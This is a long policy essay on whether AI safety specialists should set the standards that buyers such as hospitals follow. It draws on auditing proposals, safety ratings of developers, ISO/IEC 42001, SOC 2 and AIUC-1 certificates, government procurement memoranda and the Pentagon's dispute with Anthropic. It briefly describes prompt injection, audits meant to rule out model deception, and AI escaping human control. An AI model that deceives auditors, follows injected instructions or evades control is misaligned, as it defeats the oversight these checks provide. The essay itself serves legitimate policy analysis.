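1. Buyers cannot judge the safety of advanced AI.
2. AI safety specialists can judge it better.
3. Bad choices harm outsiders and reward careless developers.
4. Those who judge better should set the standard.

If all four are true, safety specialists should set the standard that buyers follow. Different writers defend different parts of this argument. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders need auditors with access to developers' confidential information, and they want governments to require such audits when they buy AI. Several co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo.

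O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung are more direct about who should write the standards. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they urge the safety community to invest in influencing technical standards for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. They explain that safety rules in the United States often begin in loose networks of industry experts who settle on good practices. Private standards bodies turn some of these practices into formal standards, and lawmakers then write the standards into law by reference, often with few changes. People who take part early can therefore shape what the law later requires. They encourage safety researchers to join the existing committees, and to consider founding a new standards body if those committees prove inadequate.

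Brundage and colleagues say that buyers can't judge AI systems for themselves, because many of the relevant details are confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Hospitals also buy scanners, drugs and lifts that their purchasing staff can't evaluate, and rely on warranties, references and the threat of a lawsuit, but somebody else has usually checked those products. AI systems, according to Brundage and colleagues, get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Their claim about buyers is therefore largely true of the underlying model for now, though it would matter less if outside checks on AI were as routine as those on lifts.

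Specialists judge better on some questions, such as whether an attacker can get past a model's safeguards, but have shown much less skill on others, such as predicting loss of control. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* objects on more basic grounds that safety depends on both the system and the place where people use it. It calls the opposite view, that safety is complete when the product leaves the factory, the "factory-gate fallacy". If the objection is right, a triage nurse who uses the system has some of the knowledge that the premise attributes to specialists.

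Defenders can reply that the nurse and the specialist should work together, which is sensible but gives the specialist only a share of the authority. Auditors' limited access also weakens the specialist's claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The best current audits reach only the lowest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A specialist who has to take the developer's word is still in a better position than a buyer who does the same, but by less than the specialist's title suggests.

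The argument for specialists is most persuasive when AI harms people who had no part in choosing it. A patient with an undetected stroke didn't choose the hospital's assistant. If the underlying model helps someone in another country attack a power station, the victims will never have heard of the hospital. Careful testing also takes a developer time and money, and buyers who can't see the difference won't pay for it. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the laboratories which put speed first captured the market. It wants safety built into how companies certify the AI they deploy, so that it changes from a "moral tax" into a "commercial moat". One reader objected that the post uses the word "safety" for several different things. The objection is fair, and it matters in practice because a certificate has to be about one of them.

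Harm to outsiders, however, is the standard reason for passing a law. When a factory poisons a river, people expect the law to stop it, not a private association of chemists to give orders to the factory's customers. The usual reply is that the law is slow or absent. *AI safety has 12 months left* notes that European compliance deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028 and that British arrangements are voluntary. O'Keefe and colleagues add that private bodies can update standards faster than governments can update regulations.

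This reply gives a hospital a reason to use some private standard as a stopgap until there is a law, but it doesn't show whose standard to use. It also gives whoever wrote it no claim to keep their position once the legislature acts. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* presents a reply to Estlund by the philosopher Jason Brennan that strengthens the argument in a different way. Brennan argues that one can object to incompetent people having power over others without claiming that experts are entitled to rule. Applied to buyers, this would mean that a hospital that can't judge an assistant shouldn't try it on patients. That seems right, and it supports a duty to get competent help, but the hospital can meet that duty with help from anyone competent, or by not buying the assistant.

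The premise that those who judge better should set the standard commits Estlund's fallacy if it means that specialists have a right to be obeyed because of what they know. Defenders can reasonably answer that buyers can consent. A hospital that signs a contract to follow a consultancy's standard gives the consultancy authority over it, within limits, much as a patient does with a surgeon. The hospital can also withdraw when the contract allows.

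Philosophers' work on political consent can help us judge whether buyers have agreed to a safety standard. A. John Simmons holds that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, dissent is easy and its consequences aren't too severe. David Hume compared citizens who supposedly consent to a government by staying in the country to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. A clinic whose insurer won't cover it without a particular certificate is in roughly the same position. Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who swings in through a boardroom window and proposes a date for the next meeting. Nobody objects, but the board hasn't agreed to the date, because the window washer had no standing to propose it. Likewise, hospitals haven't agreed to a standard just because they said nothing when a group of safety researchers published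 it.

The hospital can also consent only for itself, not for the people the assistant will sort into a queue. Harm to those people was the main reason for wanting a standard, so a private contract between the hospital and a consultancy cannot fully justify the standard.

Viehoff's paper suggests a better version of the premise. He separates the claim that people must obey experts because of their expertise from the claim that experts should fill certain offices. An office may get its authority from a vote in parliament or a decision by a hospital's board, and it may still be wise to appoint someone who knows the subject. If the board appoints a less qualified candidate, that person still has the authority. Viehoff rejects a general duty to obey experts in politics and doubts that experts have a right to the offices, but sees nothing wrong with choosing officials for their knowledge. On this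 version, safety specialists have a good case for seats on the bodies that write standards, but no special claim to decide which bodies those are.

### From advice to law

"Setting the standard" can mean anything from publishing a document to sending inspectors. The stronger the form, the more it needs besides expertise.

| Grade | What happens to the hospital group | What the specialists need |
|---|---|---|
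| Advice | It hears a recommendation and can ignore it | Evidence that they judge this question better than the group does |
| Published standard | It can compare vendors against written criteria, or use other criteria | The same, plus open reasons and methods that others can check and dispute |
| Certificate that a contract requires | It cannot buy from an uncertified vendor without breaking or changing the contract | The consent of those who sign, a practical way out, and an appeal for vendors who fail |
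| Legal mandate | It breaks the law if it buys an uncertified product | Authorisation by a legislature, courts that can review decisions, and reasons that people outside AI safety can accept |

Giving advice needs little justification because a hospital can ignore bad advice. Publishing a standard needs more, even though it isn't binding, because many buyers will adopt it without reading it and its mistakes will spread to all of them. One flaw in the private system is that many standards cost hundreds of dollars each to read, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. They want AI safety standards to be free.

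Certificates raise a harder question when everyone requires the same one. A hospital that chooses to demand a certificate, as some buyers already do, is exercising its freedom of contract. But if every insurer and large buyer demands it, a small vendor that fails the test has nowhere to sell, and a clinic that disagrees with the test can buy only certified products. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss the related question of whether experts or the public should decide which values developers build into AI. They think the better objection to leaving the decision to experts is that some people would coerce others illegitimately. Whether that objection succeeds depends partly on whether anyone can coerce users through an AI system's values. It is easier to see how people could be coerced through a certificate, because requiring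 one can close off a market.

Brundage and colleagues take the problem of legitimacy seriously in their proposal for a legal mandate. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Specialists would draft most of its standards, but the government would have to give final approval, and the power to bind would come from the state.

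A standard can, however, move up through these grades without anyone supplying the justification that the next one needs. O'Keefe and colleagues describe such a path as an opportunity, though they admit that it increases the risk of industry capture and reduces democratic accountability. They also worry that the procedural safeguards of existing standards bodies, which include open participation, balanced membership and a right of appeal, might delay or obstruct work on transformative AI. That worry is understandable for people who think time is short, but these safeguards also make a private standard acceptable to those who had no hand in writing it. A faster body without them would have a weaker case for its standards becoming law. The post does recommend that any new body seek official accreditation and be exceptionally transparent.

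Peter Cihon, who had made a similar call to the safety community in 2019, replied to the post that standards rarely influence the leading companies. They spread good practice from those companies to everybody else. That is a drawback for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe at a frontier developer, but it is most of what a hospital needs from a standard when choosing between two ordinary vendors.

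### How an occupation wins control of a task

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott explained how groups of experts come to control a kind of work. He called this control jurisdiction and thought occupations were always competing for it. A profession claims a problem by diagnosing it, reasoning about it and treating it. It defends its claim with abstract knowledge, which lets it redefine old problems as its own and take on new ones. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Americans took their private unhappiness to the clergy. Neurologists and then psychiatrists described it instead as a disorder of the nerves or the mind, and the clergy, who had no comparable theory, lost much of the work.

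Purchasing departments, security teams, lawyers and accountants can all claim some say in choosing an organisation's AI vendors, and it isn't settled who should decide. A safety consultancy gains an advantage if it persuades a hospital to think of the purchase as "managing AI risk" instead of "buying software", because managing risk involves evaluations and monitoring, which consultancies supply.

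Abbott said that occupations make their claims in the workplace, before the public and in law. A consultancy that everyone in an organisation consults before signing a contract has won its claim in one workplace. A profession that gets the state to forbid others from doing the work has a far more durable claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with tiers of certification and endorsements for specialties. This could help buyers tell good auditors from bad ones, but it would also be a step towards exclusive control of the work. The outcome could instead be one of the other settlements Abbott described, in which professions divide a task between them, one works under another, or one only advises.

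A profession that fights for a monopoly may still have real knowledge. Doctors fought hard for theirs and also learned to cure infections. But an occupation can win exclusive legal rights to do certain work before it has much to offer, as doctors did in many places, so those rights are poor evidence of its skill. A hospital considering an "accredited AI auditor" still needs to know what the accreditation body tested.

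### A bridge, a medicines list and a military contract

A structural engineer who declares a bridge unsafe can often get it closed, and hardly anyone resents this. The engineer passes Raz's test easily. Everyone who crosses the bridge wants it to stay up, engineers have long experience of which bridges fall down, and few motorists could judge its safety better themselves. Estlund's question also has an answer, because legislatures created the engineer's licence and can change its terms. The engineer can lose that licence for careless work. The authority is also narrow, since the engineer can say that the bridge will not carry lorries, but the city decides whether to repair it, replace it or run a ferry.

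AI safety is a long way from matching this. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) argues that AI developers lack what makes medicine accountable: a long-standing common profession, a formal duty to put the public first and sanctions that threaten their livelihood. The same is largely true of AI evaluators. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023) proposes licensing as the remedy and notes that medicine, law and civil engineering have adapted to change over centuries. That history is encouraging about institutions, but the comparison leaves out what they certify. Licensing works for bridges because engineers can calculate loads. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a model's chances of escaping human control, though it might be reasonable now to license people to test whether a triage assistant leaks patients' records.

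A hospital's drug committee is closer to what the hospital group needs. In many hospitals, a committee of doctors, pharmacists and nurses decides which medicines go on the approved list. A doctor who disagrees usually follows the list anyway or applies for an exception, so the committee has practical authority, not just a good reputation. The hospital gives it that authority and can change its members or abolish it. The pharmacists know more than the other members about drug interactions, and the others listen to them, but the pharmacists don't decide alone, because whether a slightly better drug is worth ten times the price depends partly on what else the hospital could do with the money.

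The hospital group could handle the triage assistant in the same way. A safety specialist would sit on a committee with an emergency physician, a triage nurse, a security officer and a patient representative. The committee would give great weight to the specialist's test results when judging whether Vendor A's updates make the assistant less reliable. The whole committee would decide how many missed strokes the hospital should accept in exchange for shorter queues. This arrangement also eases Viehoff's problem of finding the expert, because colleagues who work with the specialist for a year will learn how often the warnings come true.

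The two cases so far have a widely shared goal, but sometimes people disagree about the goal itself. In March 2026, more than 350 people signed an open letter urging the University of Edinburgh to end its partnership with OpenAI, whose contract was about to expire. According to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh staff urge university to ditch OpenAI deal* (2026), academics raised the company's links to the US military and called the partnership "unsafe" and "insecure". They feared that OpenAI did not fit the university's principles on AI and procurement.

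Specialists could help with the factual part of this dispute. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that OpenAI said its Pentagon contract barred the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and that its safeguards exceeded those in any other deal for classified AI work. Days later, Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, the company wanted to add an explicit ban on using its AI for domestic surveillance of American citizens. That ban would not cover most people in Edinburgh. Someone who knows how OpenAI deploys its models could say whether such limits are enforceable, and a security tester could say whether ChatGPT protects the university's data.

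But even if the limits hold and the data is secure, many of those who signed might still object to giving the university's money to a military supplier, while others on the campus would see nothing wrong with it, or would approve. No evaluation can settle that disagreement. Viehoff explains why expertise helps so little here. People who can't make shoes can still recognise a good shoemaker by whether the shoes fit. To check someone's record of moral judgements, though, people can only use their own moral views, so those who disagree about military work will also disagree about who the experts on it are.

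Edinburgh's governing body therefore has to decide by a procedure that the university's members can accept. The letter's appeal to the university's published principles is a good argument of the right kind. An AI safety specialist who thinks OpenAI should not work for the Pentagon is entitled to say so, with the same standing as a historian who thinks the opposite. But the university should listen to the specialist first on whether the software is secure.

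## Ratings, certificates and contract rules that already steer buyers

Specialists' judgements about AI safety already reach buyers as grades for AI companies, public statements, certificates in vendors' sales material and clauses in government contracts. Buyers can use these without first settling who has authority over AI safety. Each saves a purchasing department some work, but the people who designed it were often trying to answer a different question from the buyer's.

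### Two sets of grades

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index twice a year. SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, scores developers' written safety policies as percentages.

| Developer | Index, July 2026: overall | Index, July 2026: Current Harms | SaferAI, mid-2025 |
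|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | D- | 22% |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | – |
| xAI | F | F | 18% |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | – |
| Mistral | F | F | – |

For the Index, the institute's staff collected company documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside specialists then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

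Neither Vendor A nor Vendor B is in the Index, so the hospital group would first have to find out whose model each one uses, then decide which grade to look at. In the overall grade, "existential safety", meaning preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities, has the same weight as harm that is happening now. The Current Harms domain is closer to a hospital's concerns because it covers safety benchmarks, users' privacy and how companies responded to serious incidents. Meta finished above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but below both in that domain. But the domain also includes military use, and one reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

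The institute's own campaigns also affect the grades slightly. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, the endorsement would account for one sixtieth of the overall grade. That is far too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but a rating made for buyers would have no reason to include it. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but concedes that their backgrounds still shape their judgements. At least two of them, David Krueger and Sneha Revanur, founded organisations concerned with AI risk or regulation, and a panel of hospital managers would probably have had different priorities.

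Mistral objected that the Index penalises open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The objection has some force, because one indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company can hardly do that once people have the model on their own computers. A hospital might even prefer an open model, because patients' data could stay in the building and the model would change only when the hospital chose. But *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models also fared worst in a tracker of how models behave as agents, which found large differences between models.

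More fundamentally, the institute admits that the Index relies mainly on what companies publish and, because it cannot verify their claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed about Anthropic's C+. The trade publication eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

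SaferAI's work has a narrower subject and shows more of its reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company on each criterion, it gives a score, quotations from the policy, reasons for the score and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

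A buyer who doesn't trust the scores can still learn from the details. In many frameworks, a company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, which commits it to nothing. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove.

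However, Stelling and colleagues assess what companies have promised, not what they do. A developer with an excellent policy that its engineers ignore would score higher than a careful developer with a short policy. The frameworks also concern catastrophic risks, so the hospital group would learn very little about missed strokes from a perfect score.

The two sets of grades largely agree. Five developers have a score in every column of the table, and the Index and SaferAI put nine of the ten possible pairs in the same order, differing only on Google DeepMind and Meta. The other four developers had no full framework for SaferAI to score. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, by Goldman's reasoning about experts who follow one another. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in its safety frameworks domain, though the Index's own reviewers do the grading.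 Both also depend heavily on companies' documents, which favours developers that write a lot about safety.

### "Not a safe AI company"

In November 2026, four months after the Index ranked Anthropic first, a group of prominent people publicly condemned the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and published it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026,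 *AISN #86*).

Some of the signatories were involved in the ranking. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, signed, as did David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers. The Center for AI Safety had supplied some of the benchmarks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark writes that Anthropic is "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on self-improving AI. The institute cites Anthropic's share-sale filing, in which the company disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and a METR report with evidence that AI had nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's development work.

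A person can rank Anthropic first and sign the statement without contradiction. A C+ is a poor grade, and Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, although no company scored higher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point three weeks earlier in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), writing that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. He wrote that people's opinion of Anthropic depends on how hard they think the problems are. People who expect careful engineering to be enough will find much to admire in the company, while those who think nobody knows how to control self-improving AI will be alarmed that Anthropic is trying to build it.

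A buyer, though, has to choose among the alternatives. The statement doesn't name a safer vendor, and its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. The complaint about weakened pledges doesn't help a buyer choose either, because the Index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. The signatories say Anthropic differs from its rivals by selling itself as the safe choice, which gives buyers good reason to discount its marketing but little reason to buy from a competitor with a worse record.

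In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from current technology, including ordinary chatbot errors. Khlaaf and Tegmark both think Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved, but a company that did everything Tegmark wants might still disappoint Khlaaf. The hospital group's worries are closer to Khlaaf's.

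The number of signatures is weak evidence for the statement. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories rarely agree about AI and include both safety researchers and "accelerationists", who want to build AI as fast as possible. Agreement among such different people counts for more than agreement within one circle. But the list also includes novelists and pure mathematicians, whose opinions about an AI vendor are worth no more than a well-informed layperson's. Nobody knows how many AI safety specialists read the statement and decided not to sign.

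Some signatories have commercial interests too. Igor Babuschkin runs one AI company and co-founded another, xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic. Rumman Chowdhury's firm sells evaluations, but it could lose work from Anthropic because she signed, so self-interest may have been a reason for her not to sign. Anthropic's defenders can point to its first place in the Index, to the embedded evaluators it has let in, and to a Pentagon contract it gave up rather than drop its limits on how the military could use Claude.

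### What three certificates certify

Unlike ratings and statements, which are about developers, certificates are usually about the vendor that is bidding, and that vendor usually pays for them. A hospital that asks an AI vendor for proof of good practice is likely to receive one or more of three documents.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Committees of experts appointed by national standards bodies wrote it, and the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. To be certified, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, give named staff responsibility for them, audit itself and correct what it finds. It must also consider 38 listed controls and justify any it leaves out. An outside certification body then checks the documents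 and interviews staff. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a vendor whose management processes meet the standard can be certified even if its product is poor.

SOC 2 is older and not specific to AI. Its criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and only a certified public accountant may issue the report. BSI, a British standards and certification company, describes it as an independent examination of how an organisation manages and protects customer data. A Type 1 report covers whether the company had suitable controls, such as rules about who can open patient records, on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often a year. The report is an accountant's opinion, although salespeople often call it a certificate.

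*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that AIUC-1 aims to be a "SOC 2 for AI agents" and covers risks that existing certifications leave out. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message to make the agent misbehave. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says that an auditor must review the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts before it can pass. That is much closer to a test of the product than anything in the other two schemes. Sensiba also sells SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 services, so a vendor can get its SOC 2 examination and its AI certificate from the same firm.

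| Document | Who wrote the criteria | What the assessor examines | What a hospital would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Experts from national standards bodies | How the vendor manages its AI systems | Whether this product works |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | American accountants' institute | Whether data controls worked over a period | Whether the AI's answers are right |
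| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC and its partners | The agent's code, settings, logs and response to attacks | How often it is wrong with the hospital's patients |

Schellman, another auditing firm, says that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the organisation behind AIUC-1, provides certification, auditing and insurance, and that its founders came from Anthropic. The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which decides whether to issue the certificate. A company that earns money from certificates has a reason to issue many, but an insurer has a reason to be strict, because it has to pay when an agent it covers goes wrong. Anyone relying on the certificate would want to know how much of AIUC's business is insurance, and whether it insures the agents it certifies. The founders' old jobs matter less, but a hospital might still ask how AIUC handles agents built on Anthropic's Claude.

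AIUC developed the standard with other organisations. Sensiba lists among the developers the Cloud Security Alliance, a Stanford laboratory and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government, and says that more than 250 security leaders back the standard. Their support suggests that the criteria make sense to people who buy software for large companies, but it doesn't show that certified agents cause fewer accidents. *What to Make of AIUC-1* is probably right that a new certificate has to earn credibility through repeated scrutiny.

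### Reading Vendor A's papers

Suppose Vendor A sends the hospital group a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. The report may run to more than a hundred pages, and most buyers will be tempted just to check that it exists and file it. A more careful buyer would check its scope. QuesTek (2026), a real report on a company that makes software for designing new materials, begins with the independent auditor's report, which states the scope.

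The scope is a single product, QuesTek's ICMD Digital Platform. The hospital group should check that Vendor A's report names the triage assistant, because a vendor with several products may have had only a different one examined, such as its appointment-booking system.

An audit report also covers only a set period. QuesTek's auditor examined 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2026. If Vendor A's report covered the same year and Vendor A switched to a new model in April 2026, the auditor did not see how the vendor handled the switch. The section on change management is still useful because it should show whether Vendor A had a procedure for reviewing changes before releasing them and whether staff followed it, which is some guide to what happened in April.

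The hospital group also needs to find out which suppliers the auditor left out. METR, for example, is an evaluator that handles developers' secrets, and it runs its systems on Amazon's cloud service. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) assumes that Amazon has suitable controls, and the auditor did not examine Amazon's part. This is normal practice, and a hospital can ask Amazon for its own report. Vendor A, however, depends on a frontier developer as well as a cloud company. If the auditor treated the developer the same way, the examination did not cover the model that reads patients' symptoms.

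The auditor's opinion comes next. An unqualified opinion means that the auditor found the description fair and the controls adequate in all important respects, and a qualified one means that the auditor found this true apart from specified problems. Even an unqualified report can contain exceptions, which are individual tests that a control failed. QuesTek's auditor noted some, and QuesTek's responses are in the last section of the document, which contains other information from the company and on which auditors do not normally give an opinion. The hospital group should read the auditor's account of each failure before QuesTek's explanation of why it didn't matter. A late staff-training form is a trivial exception, but former employees still being able to log in is a serious one for anyone with patient records.

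The AIUC-1 certificate will be much shorter. According to Sensiba, the company that pays for the audit also receives an audit report and the technical evaluation results. The hospital group should ask Vendor A for all three, since the certificate alone won't show which attacks nearly succeeded. It should also check which version of the assistant the testers attacked and whether any of their prompts resembled a real patient's message. An assistant that resists thousands of attempts to extract records may still misunderstand a man who writes that he "feels funny down one side".

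After this reading, the hospital group would know a good deal about how carefully Vendor A handles data and something about how well it resists attack. The group would still have to run the comparison on past arrivals to find out how many strokes the assistant misses.

### When the buyer is a government

Governments buy so much that their contract terms can work like regulation. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda to American federal agencies. M-25-21, on using AI, presumed that certain uses were "high-impact", including diagnosing and treating patients. For these uses, agencies had to test a system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it and make sure people could oversee it. M-25-22, on buying AI, told agencies to protect their data, avoid depending on one vendor, write contracts that let them keep checking a system's performance,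 and require notice before a vendor added new AI features. A federal veterans' hospital buying Vendor A's assistant would have a right to the warning about model changes that the invented hospital group has to negotiate for.

A further memorandum in December 2025 reflected a different idea of trustworthiness. It required agencies to put two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into contracts for large language models. As the customer, the government asked for what its elected leadership wanted. Few AI safety specialists would have put ideological neutrality at the top of their list, and many would doubt that anyone can measure it.

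The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, has published an argument that gives grounds for doubting this use of purchasing. Public buyers, it says, lack the skill and the position to act as regulators, and may be captured by whoever supplies the standards. The hospital group also lacks the skill. Even excellent staff wouldn't solve the problem of position, because a purchasing officer sees only one contract, is under pressure to get a service running, and has no power over what the vendor sells to anyone else. A regulator can investigate a whole industry and punish a company that it doesn't buy from.

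The worry about capture applies to certificates. An agency without its own experts will tend to copy contract clauses, and "the vendor must hold certificate X" is the easiest to copy. The body that issues certificate X can then change what the agency buys by changing the certificate's criteria, although nobody in government appointed that body. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI. Governments that do so could reduce this risk by requiring particular evidence in their contracts, such as error rates on the agency's own cases, and accepting it from any competent tester.

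Contract terms also decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says it is still unclear whether the companies that develop AI systems or the customers that buy them should be accountable. A certificate can make this worse, because the hospital that asked for it and the vendor that got it may both believe they have done their duty.

### The Pentagon's case against a cautious vendor

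In 2026 the American defence department penalised Anthropic, whose safety limits it did not want. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, and Anthropic gave up the contract, as the Future of Life Institute recounts in the Index. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work, including as a subcontractor. The laws behind such designations are mainly about the danger that an adversary could sabotage a system or spy through it.

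Anthropic has so far won one court ruling and lost another. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

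The majority's concern is reasonable for any buyer. The hospital group has much the same worry about Vendor A's updates, because someone outside the hospital can change how the assistant behaves. But the concern applies to every developer that trains and updates the models its customers use, and the Pentagon kept buying from others, including OpenAI, which said its own contract contained similar limits. The dispute therefore seems to have been at least partly about who gets to set and enforce such limits.

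It was also hard for Anthropic to check whether its limits were being followed. The Index describes how journalists pressed Dario Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A court has accepted that Anthropic has too much control over its models, which is compatible with Amodei's admission because a developer can shape a model's behaviour in training and still see very little of what happens on a classified network.

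The designation might matter to the hospital group if the group treats soldiers under a defence contract, because its lawyers would have to work out whether it may use a product built on Claude. The designation is no evidence that Claude is worse at recognising a stroke.

### Whether any of this changes what organisations buy

There appears to be no published study of whether a good safety rating or an AI certificate wins a vendor more business. The Pentagon's designation plainly affects purchases, but it does so through legal force, which a safety grade such as a C+ does not have.

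Most of the evidence comes from people who sell certificates. Chris Roe, a partner at Sensiba, says that companies are asking their AI vendors "questions that policies alone cannot settle". BSI tells potential clients that SOC 2 is most valuable to companies that are American or have American customers. The claim that buyers want SOC 2 reports is believable, because vendors probably wouldn't keep paying for long examinations if no customer asked for them. It is less clear that buyers want AI certificates to the same extent. Even a buyer who always asks for a certificate may not read it, or may choose the vendor it would have chosen anyway.

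The condemnation of Anthropic is a rough test of whether such statements influence investors, rather than buyers. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the company raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement appeared, in the largest share sale ever. The statement didn't stop the sale, though nobody can say how much Anthropic would have raised without it. Investors may also have read the charge about self-improving AI as good news for profits.

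Ratings could also help buyers indirectly, by changing what developers do. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But the Index has graded companies since 2024, and reviewers for its fourth edition found the leading ones retreating from earlier promises. The retreat might have been worse without the grades, but competition between developers has evidently influenced them more.

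A researcher could measure how certificates affect buyers fairly easily. They could compare how often vendors won contracts before and after getting a certificate, alongside similar vendors that never applied. They could also give purchasing staff the same pair of bids, attaching the certificate sometimes to one and sometimes to the other. Either study could still miss an important effect on vendors that never bid. If large buyers refuse to consider uncertified vendors, a small company with a good triage assistant but no money for an audit won't submit a bid, and a hospital group looking for such a tool won't know the company exists.

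## The growth of the AI assurance business

A vendor that needs a certificate and a hospital that wants to know what the certificate is worth will probably both have to hire an assurance firm. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimated that Britain had about 524 such firms in 2024, which employed 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. The last figure is gross value added, the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they use to produce it, so it is lower than their sales.

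### Who sells AI assurance and who buys it

Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in AI assurance. Another 182 offer it alongside other lines of business, and 33 are organisations that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. The largest group, 225 firms, develops AI. DSIT suggests this may be because developers can see how they built their models, while outside assessors have to ask for that information. But people in the department's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer seeking a profit.

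The count leaves out nonprofits and universities because they don't sell services commercially, so an organisation like METR would add nothing to the £1.01 billion, however much it discovered about a model.

The firms mostly sell advice, training and procedures, or software that tests AI systems. Larger providers tend to offer a full audit over the life of a system, with recommendations written for the client. Smaller ones tend to offer a more hands-off review of how the client governs its AI, so a hospital that hires one for its expertise may get a review of its paperwork.

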